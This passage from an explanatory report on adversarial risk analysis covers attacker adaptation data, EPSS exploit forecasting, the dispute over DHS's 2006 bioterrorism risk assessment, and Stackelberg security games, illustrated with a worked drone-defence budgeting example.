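before introducing a new exploit. Here $C$ is the cost of developing it, $r$ is the income from each computer he takes over, and $N$ is the number of computers he could target. $\Delta\theta$ is the extra share of them that the new exploit would reach, $\lambda$ is the rate at which owners repair their systems, and $\delta$ is the rate at which he discounts future income. The more the new exploit costs, the longer he waits. He moves sooner if it would open up many computers that he can't already reach. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up none, so he has little reason to develop an exploit for it.

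Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They built about 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of attacks on similar computers and the time between them. The second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the gap reached about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

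Mass attackers also mostly kept to one exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was the first one rearranged, with different variable names. Results for server software were less clear.

The records have limits. Allodi and colleagues extracted them in 2013 and could not tell which attacks came from the same person. Symantec's software recorded an attack when it matched a known signature, so a really new method might not appear. The pattern could also have other explanations. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, and everyone else has to wait for them. But for a defender deciding what to expect next year, it may not matter much whether attackers are slow because they are lazy or because they are waiting for new exploits.

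Mass attackers in this model adapt to the state of all the computers they might attack. If one company patches a flaw, the attacker's income hardly changes, so he keeps using the same exploit. He switches only after a large share of the computers have been patched. A single defender facing such attackers can treat the likelihood of each attack as given, because his own choices barely affect it.

### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

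If attackers are slow to change, past attacks should help to predict future ones. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) relies on this to estimate, every day, the probability that somebody will exploit each publicly listed software flaw within the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses the flaw's age, the software's maker, any published exploit code and many other features.

Such a forecast is valuable because attackers leave most flaws alone. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research in which only about 5% of known flaws had been exploited, while companies repaired about 16% a month. If companies knew which flaws attackers would exploit, they could in principle repair all of them.

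Version 5 of EPSS, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by the model's developer, Empirical Security, reports an accuracy score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. On this scale, random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Those numbers have little practical meaning, but Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives a more concrete comparison. Many organisations repair every flaw rated 7 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10. That rule selects about half of all flaws and includes roughly 75% of those that attackers exploit in the following month, but attackers exploit only 6% of the flaws it selects. EPSS version 4 included about the same share of exploited flaws while selecting only 6% of all flaws, and attackers exploited 47% of those it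 selected.

New flaws are harder to predict. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that flaws had 30 days after publication. They left out flaws already on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, then counted how many of the top 5% under each scoring system were added to the list in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to the list | Caught by EPSS v4 | Caught by CVSS |
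|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 in 2025, so EPSS did much better than chance, but it still missed 24. The 2026 figures are too small to show which system did better. So many flaws had the same CVSS score that breaking ties differently could have changed the CVSS count from 4 to anything from 1 to 5.

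Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before the government listed them. A 50% threshold is demanding for such rare events. Only about one flaw in a thousand in the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied later joined the list, so a flaw with a score of 10% would already deserve attention.

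EPSS can sometimes support the case for likelihood scores, but not for static ones. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that EPSS's developers retrain the model regularly and that its daily scores respond to new exploit code and changes in attackers' activity. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published in December 2025 whose score was 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days. The government added it to the list the following March. An assessor who had kept the first score would have badly underestimated the flaw.

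The rules behind the scores seem to last much longer than the scores themselves. Empirical Security reports that version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years, so the features that made a flaw attractive to attackers in 2023 evidently still did in 2025. Critics of likelihood scores who say that intelligent attackers are unpredictable have to explain why accuracy fell so little.

But EPSS predicts whether anybody, anywhere, will exploit a flaw. It doesn't account for a particular organisation's defences, as Koscinski and colleagues point out, and it isn't designed to predict how one opponent will respond to one defender's repair. A drone unit could use it to decide which flaws in its office computers to fix first, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether an enemy who gives up on camouflage will start poisoning labels.

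Mell and Spring explain that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, because the system's designers deliberately left past exploitation out of the inputs. Attackers who avoid work prefer these flaws. Mell and Spring suggest setting the score to 100% for any flaw on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### If new exploits become cheap

The attacker in Allodi and colleagues' model is slow because $C$, the cost of a new exploit, is high. They note that if $C$ falls to zero, the model allows the all-powerful attacker of traditional security advice, who can use any flaw at any time. The Internet Explorer case suggests that real attackers would respond to a lower cost in the same way, since they added a second exploit when they could make it by copying the first.

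AI systems that find flaws and write working code lower $C$. Their effect on attackers' habits is harder to establish, and the Symantec records are from before these tools existed. Empirical Security says that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has recommended EPSS to help security teams prepare for an AI-driven surge in vulnerabilities. Such a surge gives attackers more flaws to choose from, but it doesn't by itself make them switch more often.

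If attackers had already begun to switch much faster, forecasts based on their old habits should be getting worse. EPSS version 4 caught 27% of the exploited flaws in early 2026, down from 40% in 2025, but the later group had only 11 flaws. Catching two more would have raised the share to 45%, so the drop is not evidence of a change. Version 5 improved on version 4 in May 2026, which suggests that past attacks still helped predict new ones then.

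AI also speeds up some changes of attack more than others. It can help an attacker write a new exploit or design a new camouflage pattern in an afternoon, but getting an accomplice hired at an image-labelling company or gaining access to a supplier that delivers model updates still takes months. Attackers may therefore become much quicker to change their software but remain slow to change anything that depends on people or physical access.

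### When attackers switch

How far attackers shift depends heavily on their skill and money. Mass attackers mostly take exploits from a shared pool, and Allodi and colleagues expect them to stay with what works. The researchers exclude specialised groups from this, because such groups pick a few valuable targets, study them in advance and build attacks for them, sometimes using flaws that nobody else knows about. They also mention that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards update their methods quickly, even though these criminals have only a few methods and need physical access.

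Even for skilled attackers, some switches are harder than others. A group that could hijack an aircraft in 1972 probably already had the weapons and people for a kidnapping, so it could respond to metal detectors by doing little more than changing its plan. A hacker whose exploit stops working may have to pay for months of development. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to shift most towards attacks that use what they already have.

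An attacker also has to notice the defence. Every passenger could see the metal detectors. Kyle Hunt, a management scientist at the University at Buffalo, has studied how public announcements of new security technology affect attackers' decisions. Richter (2025) reports in *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* that announcing something like a better baggage scanner may show attackers which places are defended and how. The drone unit's opponent could find out about a retrained model by testing his camouflage against a captured drone.

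Some attackers want a particular target, while others will take any that serves their purpose. According to an evidence summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, strong defences at the US embassy in Turkey led an al-Qaeda cell to attack a less protected British consulate in 2003. An attacker who insists on one target has to change method instead. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which covers attacks from 1970 to 2016, finds that militants use suicide attacks more often against well-defended targets, including military ones, and succeed with them more often there. This compares targets, so it doesn't show the same group changing its method after a new defence, but it is consistent with that.

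A red team in particular has to distinguish attackers who change targets from those who change methods. A homeowner can count a lock as a success if the burglar moves to another house, because his own risk has fallen, but he still has to deal with an opponent who stays and tries another method. Much of the reassuring evidence from crime concerns attackers who were free to go elsewhere or give up.

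States that oppose a military system are probably near the adaptive end on most of these counts. They have money and skilled staff, and they can prepare several methods at once. They also want to defeat this particular enemy's drones, so attacking someone else's would not serve their purpose. But how much of the defence they can see varies, and their slower methods may take years to prepare. They will most likely switch quickly to attacks they have already prepared and slowly to anything else.

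This is an inference from other kinds of attackers, because there is very little direct evidence. Allodi et al. (2015) left industrial and espionage attackers out of *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of their work, saying there was "little or no data to validate the model". Militaries rarely publish what their opponents did after a repair, and they may not know themselves. Intelligence that the drone unit's opponent has someone inside the labelling company would therefore be more useful than any average rate of displacement, because the opponent could then switch to poisoned labels almost at once.

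## Should analysts assign probabilities to terrorists' choices?

In its 2006 assessment of the risk of a biological attack, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to turn experts' knowledge of terrorists into probabilities for what terrorists would do. It used the probabilities to rank 28 biological agents (germs and toxins that could serve as weapons). The White House had ordered such assessments every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. DHS completed the first one on 31 January 2006, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007).

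DHS then asked the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that advises the government on science, to review its method. In 2008 the council's committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS accepted many of the committee's suggestions but rejected that advice. Both sides agreed that terrorists adapt to defences, but they disagreed about whether experts could allow for this when choosing probabilities or whether the probabilities had to come from a model of the terrorist's decision.

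### A biological attack as an event tree

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes an event tree that Battelle, a research contractor, built using methods from nuclear safety. The tree has 17 stages. At 12 of them, the terrorist makes a choice, such as how often to attack, what kind of target to pick and which biological agent to use. At the other five, the authorities may detect or stop the attack. Experts assigned probabilities to the branches at every stage, so the assessment treated a terrorist's choice of agent the same way a nuclear safety analysis treats the failure of a pump.

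Each path through the whole tree is one scenario, and a complete tree could have about a billion scenarios. Many paths end early, for instance because the terrorist fails to make the agent. Battelle also analysed each agent separately, and the largest of those trees had 192,928 scenarios. Given the choice of agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. The computer added up the expected deaths from each agent's scenarios, and DHS divided each agent's risk by the total so that the 28 figures summed to 1.

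The experts gave a range for each probability, and the computer solved each tree 500 times with different draws from the ranges. The committee showed that the ranges made no difference to the overall distribution of deaths. If $\xi_i$ is the uncertain probability of branch $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the probability of $x$ deaths on that branch, then the overall probability of $x$ deaths is

$$f(x) = \sum_i E[\xi_i]\, f_i(x),$$

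which contains only the average of each range, $E[\xi_i]$. DHS replied that without the ranges, officials would have taken the ranking as more certain than it was. Both points are correct. But a range expresses doubt about a probability, and it does not make the probability respond to a change in the defence.

### An output or an input?

The National Research Council committee's main objection was that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", at least for decisions as complex as these.

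Suppose scientists discover that one of the agents in the 2006 assessment is much deadlier than anyone had thought. A terrorist who hears of this has a new reason to use it. The assessment's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability of a terrorist choosing that agent would stay where the experts had set it.

In an event tree, the probability of each branch depends on the branches before it. This suits a reactor, because whether a pump fails doesn't depend on what the failure would lead to. But a terrorist chooses a biological agent early on because of what he expects it to do at the end. In a decision tree, the analyst works backwards from the end, calculates the expected damage of each option, and assumes the terrorist picks the one with the highest expected damage wherever he has a choice. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a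 chapter published by the National Academies, the committee proposed converting the DHS event tree into a decision tree, while keeping probabilities for chance events and the government's actions. It also proposed a game-theoretic model, and an optimisation model in which the defender invests before the attacker chooses.

An invented example shows how the change can affect a decision. Terrorists can use agent X, which would kill 1,000 people on average, or agent Y, which would kill 3,000. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the terrorists will choose X and a 20% chance that they will choose Y. The government can afford only one of two countermeasures. One would cut the deaths from X to 200, and the other would cut the deaths from Y to 500.

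| Countermeasure | Expected deaths with the experts' fixed probabilities | Expected deaths if the terrorist sees the defence and picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Against X | 760 | 3,000 |
| Against Y | 900 | 1,000 |

With fixed probabilities, the government should protect people against X, because that appears to save 640 lives, while protecting them against Y appears to save 500. But if the terrorist wants to kill as many people as possible, he was going to use Y anyway, so protecting against X saves nobody and protecting against Y saves 2,000 people.

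Five members of the committee also made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts applying the DHS method before September 11, 2001, and giving small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the attack look insignificant. But any scenario gets a small probability if the analyst describes it in enough detail. Dividing one scenario into ten equally likely variants gives each a tenth of the risk but leaves the total unchanged, and DHS ranked biological agents by their total risk. Experts might well have underrated the danger in 2001, but not because they multiplied probabilities.

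### The department's reply

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and reasoning, including the likely consequences of an attack, so the probabilities already took terrorists' intelligence into account. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had defended this idea at a meeting in February 2007, and DHS complained that the final report omitted his view. Analysts also have incomplete evidence of what terrorists actually do, which a model that starts from assumed goals could leave out.

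Experts can look ahead when they estimate probabilities, even if the tree doesn't model that reasoning, which answers the charge that the assessment took no account of intelligent adversaries. But their estimates depend on the defences they know about, and don't change when the government buys a new vaccine unless someone asks them again. The National Academies committee also doubted that the experts had gone into such depth, noting that most of them worked for Battelle and that it had seen no evidence that they had analysed the whole decision.

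DHS's criticism of the committee's alternative was stronger. A model in which terrorists always choose the most damaging option assumes that they know which option that is. The US government had spent about a decade modelling biological attacks and still could not always predict their consequences, and DHS did not expect terrorists to have models as good. It also thought that terrorists' aims were too complex to reduce to one quantity. To predict their choices, analysts would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would do, and DHS said that no such data existed.

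Whether a countermeasure saves lives can depend on what the terrorist believes. In the example, suppose he initially chooses X, which kills 1,000 people, because he wrongly thinks that Y would kill only 400. If the government visibly protects people against X, he expects X to kill only 200, so he switches to Y and kills 3,000. But if he thinks that Y would kill only 100, he stays with X and kills 200. The government may have no way of discovering which he believes.

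This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting the attack, but it doesn't favour the DHS method, because an expert who has to assign a probability to the terrorist's choice lacks the same information. The committee had also said that its approach did not require predicting terrorists' actions and would give a conservative estimate of risk. In the example, protecting against Y limits expected deaths to 1,000 whatever the terrorist believes, but the government gives up the chance of the outcome with only 200 deaths.

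DHS also supported its ranking with a simpler method that it had run in parallel, a multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options against several criteria. This analysis confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The committee gave it three sentences, although DHS had described it over 58 pages. The agreement between the methods is some evidence that the ranking did not merely reflect the event tree's structure. It would be stronger evidence if analysts could check either method against real attacks, but there have been too few. The agreement also does not show that the ranking would hold if the defences changed.

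DHS also argued that the committee had presented one side of a scientific disagreement as settled. In papers that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported the views of seven specialists. Five agreed with them that PRA and event trees are useful tools for terrorism risk. The other two, Yacov Haimes and Vicki Bier, had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods. Bier helped develop the model, described earlier, in which protecting one location makes attacks on others more likely.

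The poll shows that PRA had respectable supporters, but they might not have defended the 2006 assessment. The specialists answered only about PRA in general and were not necessarily familiar with the assessment. The two sides also disagreed less than their language suggests. The committee recommended new models of terrorists "in addition to using event trees", which is close to what Haimes and Bier wanted.

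Some of the committee's other criticisms had little to do with adaptation. For example, it found a mistake in the DHS formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability $\lambda$ and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is $1/(1-\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.9$ that is 10, but the DHS formula gave about 1.25. DHS admitted the error and said it cancelled out when the risks were divided by their total.

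The committee objected to that division too, because it hides the size of the risk. If a new detector cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, every figure in the ranking would stay the same. DHS replied that its customers wanted relative risks and that it could easily remove the division. Neither fault is a reason to give up PRA, but the committee's point about repeated attacks does concern adaptation. It expected all the probabilities in the tree to change after a first attack, as they had after September 11, so the analysts would have to start again.

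### Starting from a baseline

Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that the probability of an attack depends on the defence and changes over time. In the technical note that DHS published with their poll, they proposed assessing the probabilities for a baseline of present defences and terrorists' present motives and abilities. Experts must reassess them when the government introduces a new defence. For example, they expected that defending airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would discourage terrorists from trying such missiles at all.

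In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors defended this use of PRA in the journal *Risk Analysis*. One co-author, Steven Bennett, had managed the assessment at DHS. They wrote, in a passage Brown and Cox quote, that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning a probability on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural or engineered systems.

In the notation used earlier, they begin with $P(i \mid d_0)$, the probability of attack $i$ under the present defence, and replace it with $P(i \mid d)$ when the defence changes to $d$. The new probability accounts for changes in the attacker's choices, so a static likelihood score fails by their standard as well as the committee's. The committee's test about a newly discovered danger is also no longer convincing if the experts revise their figures whenever they learn of such a danger.

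The revision has to come before the government buys either of two countermeasures, because the better choice depends on how terrorists would respond to each. In the example with agents X and Y, the experts would have to estimate in advance how far protection against X would raise the probability of Y. If they expected that probability to rise from 20% to just over 25%, and expected protection against Y to leave the terrorists' choices unchanged, protection against Y would become the better purchase. A panel that met only after the purchase would discover this shift of about five percentage points too late to change the decision.

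Revising a large tree is also a lot of work. According to the National Academies, the 2006 assessment needed at least 5,448 distinct probabilities for each agent. A new vaccine would leave many of them unchanged, but analysts would have to work out which ones. A model of the terrorist's decision produces new choices as soon as the analyst changes the defence. It relies on an assumption about his aims that may be wrong, but anyone can see the assumption and try a different one, which is much harder to do with a number that a panel has agreed on.

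The committee's objection applies to PRA as engineers use it, because an ordinary event tree has no rule for how a person's choice responds to a defence. Analysts can supply that rule with a model or repeated expert judgement and put the resulting probabilities into the tree. They can then use the tree to calculate the risk correctly.

### When the records point the wrong way

Brown and Cox think even careful revision may fail, because the attackers know things that the experts don't. In one of their invented examples, a defender has records of 2,111 past attacks of two types, A and B. Type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%. The defender can strengthen defences against only one type. Defending against A looks like the better choice, and driving some attackers to B looks like a further benefit, since B usually fails.

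But there are two kinds of attacker, which the defender's records do not separate:

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds about twice as often with B. The pooled records show a higher success rate for A only because elite attackers made nearly all the A attacks and ordinary attackers made nearly all the B attacks. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. If the new defence pushed everyone to B and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. A defender who trusted the pooled records would expect it to fall to 11%.

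The example doesn't explain why elite attackers choose A more than 98% of the time if B works so much better. They may prefer A because it does more damage. They may also use B only on the rare occasions when conditions are perfect, in which case their success rate with B would drop if they used it regularly. Eleven attempts are too few to tell. So the detailed records may not predict the effect of the defence either, although a defender who had them would at least know not to rely on the pooled records.

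The example also doesn't show that a decision model is better than an event tree. A defender who knew about the two kinds of attacker could add a branch for them to his tree and use the correct rates. Without that knowledge, he could put 46% and 11% into a decision model and wrongly conclude that attackers who want to succeed prefer A. Every method suffers when the defender lacks information. The National Academies committee recommended red teams partly because it thought that having people play the terrorists and try to win was a relatively inexpensive way for officials to learn what they had overlooked. It added that red teams reveal weaknesses but do not directly show how to divide money among defences.

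Ezell answered in a letter to the journal. In their reply, Brown and Cox quote his complaint that they had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. They responded that analysts cannot do this if the terrorists know more than the analysts do. This is true of particular secrets, such as which plan has just passed a test, but it is less convincing as a general rule. An analyst who doesn't know a secret can still consider what the terrorist would do in each possible case and weigh the possibilities. Brown and Cox's own advice to plan for a set of possible probabilities depends on somebody doing this.

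The two sides also argued about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that expert judgements of what nations, combatants and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a crisis-warning system sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox then quoted an evaluation of the system, which said that a naive model could come close to that standard using whether a country had been in conflict in the previous period and a few facts such as population and mountains. A model that used only the past record would miss every new conflict and every ending of an old one.

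If attackers usually repeat themselves, as the mass attackers in the previous section do, a static likelihood score will be right most of the time. But it will be wrong when they change methods, which is when the defender most needs it. Tetlock's result has less bearing on the 2006 assessment because it concerns political forecasts in general, not the experts who worked for DHS.

### What is wrong with the formula?

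Before he wrote with Brown, Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors, that the resulting risks do not add up properly across targets, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget. He also found the formula's inputs subjective and ambiguous.

An invented example shows how correlation between attempts and success can distort a risk estimate. A depot has a guard on half of all nights, and a thief tries to break in only when he sees no guard. On an unguarded night, there is a 20% chance that he tries and, if he does, a 90% chance that he succeeds. An attempt on a guarded night would have a 10% chance of success. An assessor who averages each factor over all nights gets a 10% probability of an attempt and a 50% probability of success, and multiplies them to get a 5% probability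 of a successful break-in. The true probability is 9%.

The assessor made this error by forgetting that vulnerability depends partly on when the attacker strikes, as it did with Brown and Cox's patient attacker. The thief succeeds in 90% of his attempts, and with that figure the formula gives the correct answer of 10% times 90%, or 9%. Organisations that ask one team to score threat and another to score vulnerability are likely to make the same mistake.

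Adding up risks goes wrong when targets depend on each other. If either of two power substations can supply a city on its own, losing one does little harm but losing both causes a blackout. Assessors who score them separately will find almost no risk. Brown and Cox make a similar complaint about the electric grid, where the important question is whether an attack could cause a blackout like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. This is an objection to scoring targets one at a time rather than to PRA, since engineers use event trees to follow combinations of failures.

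Cox's point about budgets would hold even if attackers never adapted. A high score shows that a danger is large, but not that spending will reduce it. Suppose a million dollars would cut one risk from 10 units to 9, or another from 4 units to 1. The money should go to the smaller risk. Assessors who funded risks in order of their scores could still spend badly, even if they updated the likelihoods every day.

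Aven and Guikema (2015), in *On the Concept and Definition of Terrorism Risk*, argued that analysts should use definitions of terrorism risk based solely on probability and consequence cautiously or not at all. They would instead define it by the threats and attacks, their consequences and the uncertainties, all in the context of adversaries who adapt.

Their definition makes it harder to forget that the attacker will respond. But analysts can also account for his response with $P(i \mid d)$, using only probabilities and consequences. So the objection is decisive against a fixed probability but much weaker against one that analysts work out for each defence. An official also can't decide which vaccine to buy from a description of interacting adversaries alone. She has to compare the options, using either probabilities or a rule that doesn't require them.

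### What the department did next

By its own account, DHS had added indirect economic losses and environmental and agricultural damage to the 2008 assessment before the review came out, and had budgeted for work on decision-analysis models in fiscal year 2009. It still reported relative risks, calculated slightly differently. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the 2008 changes would alter the committee's assessment of the method.

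DHS was conciliatory in public. It promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates, which left it free to decide which ones qualified.

The committee had also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive weapons. By then the White House had ordered a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with a deadline of June 2008. Jay Cohen, the under secretary in charge of science at DHS, told the Senate that the success of the 2006 assessment had led to the order and that the work was on schedule.

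In 2010, a wider National Academies review of risk analysis at DHS concluded that the department's long-term success in this field depended partly on having enough well-trained risk experts on its own staff. DHS had relied heavily on a contractor for its 2006 assessment, one weakness that in-house experts would have addressed. An organisation that employs such experts can more easily revise its probabilities after every change in the defence.

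The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that DHS still had no written procedures for developing these assessments. Officials intended to have them by June 2012, according to GAO's *National Preparedness*. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that the department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004, and that they had directly informed 2 of the 12 response plans GAO identified.

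For those two plans, the planners used the assessments because they considered them more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. This counts in DHS's favour, since an imperfect assessment can still be better than what officials would otherwise use. But it may be weak evidence about the disputed probabilities, because people who plan the response to an attack mainly need to know how many victims to expect and what treatment those victims will need. They can use those estimates without knowing how likely a terrorist is to choose one agent over another.

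## How does a Stackelberg security game replace the likelihood score?

A Stackelberg security game models a defender who commits to an allocation of resources and an attacker who observes it before choosing a target. Analysts estimate what each attack would be worth to the two sides, rather than how likely it is, and use those values to work out which one the attacker would choose under any given defence. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one of two firms moves first.

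### Players, moves and payoffs

The defender is the leader and divides limited resources, such as patrol boats, inspectors or testing time, among the targets. This gives each target $i$ a coverage $t_i$ between 0 and 1. For a patrol, coverage is the probability that a guard is there. In the drone example, the targets are the three methods of attack, and coverage is the share of a full test each receives. The attacker is the follower, who learns the coverage of every target and then attacks one.

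Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, set out the usual payoffs. Each target has four, because the defender and the attacker each get one amount if the attacked target is covered and another if it isn't. With $d$ for the defender, $a$ for the attacker, $c$ for covered and $u$ for uncovered, the expected payoffs from an attack on target $i$ are

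$$U_d(i,t) = t_i\,U_d^c(i) + (1-t_i)\,U_d^u(i), \qquad U_a(i,t) = t_i\,U_a^c(i) + (1-t_i)\,U_a^u(i).$$

The attacker's best response is the target with the highest $U_a$. If the defender has $m$ units of resources, he solves

$$\max_t \; U_d(i^*,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad i^* \in \arg\max_i U_a(i,t), \quad \sum_i t_i \le m, \quad 0 \le t_i \le 1.$$

The last two conditions keep the defender within his budget. The first requires the attack $i^*$ to be the attacker's best choice against the defender's allocation $t$, so $i^*$ can change whenever $t$ does. A computer can solve the problem one target at a time. For each target, it finds the defender's best allocation among those that would make the attacker choose that target. It then keeps the best of these allocations. The winning allocation and the attacker's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

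The attacker's best response determines $P(i \mid d)$, the probability of attack $i$ under defence $d$. This probability is 1 for the attacker's best option and 0 for the rest, unless several options tie. Analysts can calculate it for defences that nobody has bought yet.

Letting the opponent see one's plan sounds like a handicap, but it can help. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, give a small example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

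| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays up, because up gives him one more than down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 2. Suppose instead that the leader commits to choosing between up and down by a coin toss, and the follower knows this. Left is then worth 0.5 to the follower on average and right is worth 1, so the follower plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

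The leader can improve on the coin by playing up more often, as much as two-thirds of the time. At that point the follower gains the same from left and right, and the leader gets 3.67 if he plays right but only 1.67 if he plays left. Most researchers use the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. A cautious leader would play up slightly less than two-thirds of the time, so that the follower gains more from playing right.

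Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this fragility is typical. In almost every game where the leader's best commitment is random, the follower has another reply that is just as good for him and worse for the leader. Zero-sum games are an exception because one side's gain is the other's loss, so replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

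### The drone example as a game

Suppose that the opponent wants to do as much damage as possible to the drone unit, which makes the game zero-sum. If $D_i$ is the damage of an untested attack, attack $i$ does $D_i(1-t_i)$ after testing, and the unit's problem becomes

$$\min_{t,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_i\,(1-t_i) \le v \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_i t_i \le 1, \quad t_i \ge 0.$$

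Here $v$ is the damage from the worst attack that remains. If the unit puts its whole budget into the camouflage (attack A), the opponent poisons the labels (attack B) and does 5 units of damage. If it divides the budget in proportion to the risk scores, A gets 75%, B gets 18% and the tampered update (attack C) gets 7%. The opponent still uses B and does 4.11 units of damage.

To find the best allocation, the unit can start with the most damaging attack. Spending one-sixth of the budget on A brings it down from 6 to 5, level with B. Bringing A and B down to 4, level with C, takes 53% of the budget in all. The unit uses the remaining 47% to lower all three together to 3.24. The final shares are about 46% for A, 35% for B and 19% for C. Taking budget away from any of the three would push that attack above 3.24, and the opponent would use it.

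| Budget shares (A, B, C) | Damage if the likelihood scores stay true | Damage if the opponent responds |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 75%, 18%, 7% | 2.24 | 4.11 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.73 | 4 |
| 46%, 35%, 19% | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Under the equalised allocation, an opponent who never responds does 3.24 units of damage on average instead of 1.4, because the unit has spent more than half of its budget on attacks that he seldom uses. Whether the allocation is worth this extra damage depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt, which adversarial risk analysis is meant to estimate.

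The size of the benefit also depends on the numbers used. In an example from *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which presents software for two-level problems of this kind, the payoffs have the same form but are randomly generated, and the optimised allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage. In the drone example, the optimised allocation cuts the damage by only 19%, from 4 to 3.24.

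If the unit spends its whole budget on A, the opponent chooses B with probability 1, although the assessors gave it 0.2. Under the equalised allocation he is indifferent, since every attack does 3.24 in damage. We can still get probabilities from the game by working out which odds he would pick if the unit could learn them before dividing its budget. If he always chose B, the unit would test B. To prevent the unit from exploiting his odds, he has to choose A 27% of the time, B 32% and C 41%, because testing then reduces the damage by the same amount wherever the unit does it.

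C gets the highest probability here, even though it does the least damage and the assessors rated it least likely, because the opponent has to threaten a weak attack more often than a strong one to make it equally worth defending against. The three percentages describe the opponent who is hardest to exploit. A higher percentage doesn't mean that he prefers that attack, and the unit shouldn't read them as a forecast of how often it will meet each attack.

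### Accidents and opponents

The first and last rows of the table illustrate a contrast in *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) between defending sites against probabilistic risk, which comes from chance, and against strategic risk, which comes from an opponent. The best policy against probabilistic risk is to concentrate resources on the priority sites where they have the greatest effect, but against strategic risk the defender should spread resources to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites.

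Golany and colleagues add that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally. In the drone example, the proportional split does moderately well in both columns, but a unit that wants a compromise can do better. Moving C's 7% to A would leave the responding opponent's best attack at 4.11 and lower the damage under the fixed scores from 2.24 to 1.97. The opponent would still prefer B, because C does only 4 units of damage untested.

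Spreading the budget across every attack is not always right against an opponent, either. If the tampered update did only 2 points of damage, the unit would spend nothing on it, because splitting the budget between A and B alone would still leave each of them at 2.73, which is higher than 2. In this model, an attack is worth testing only if it would otherwise be the opponent's best remaining option.

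### Investing before an attack and responding after it

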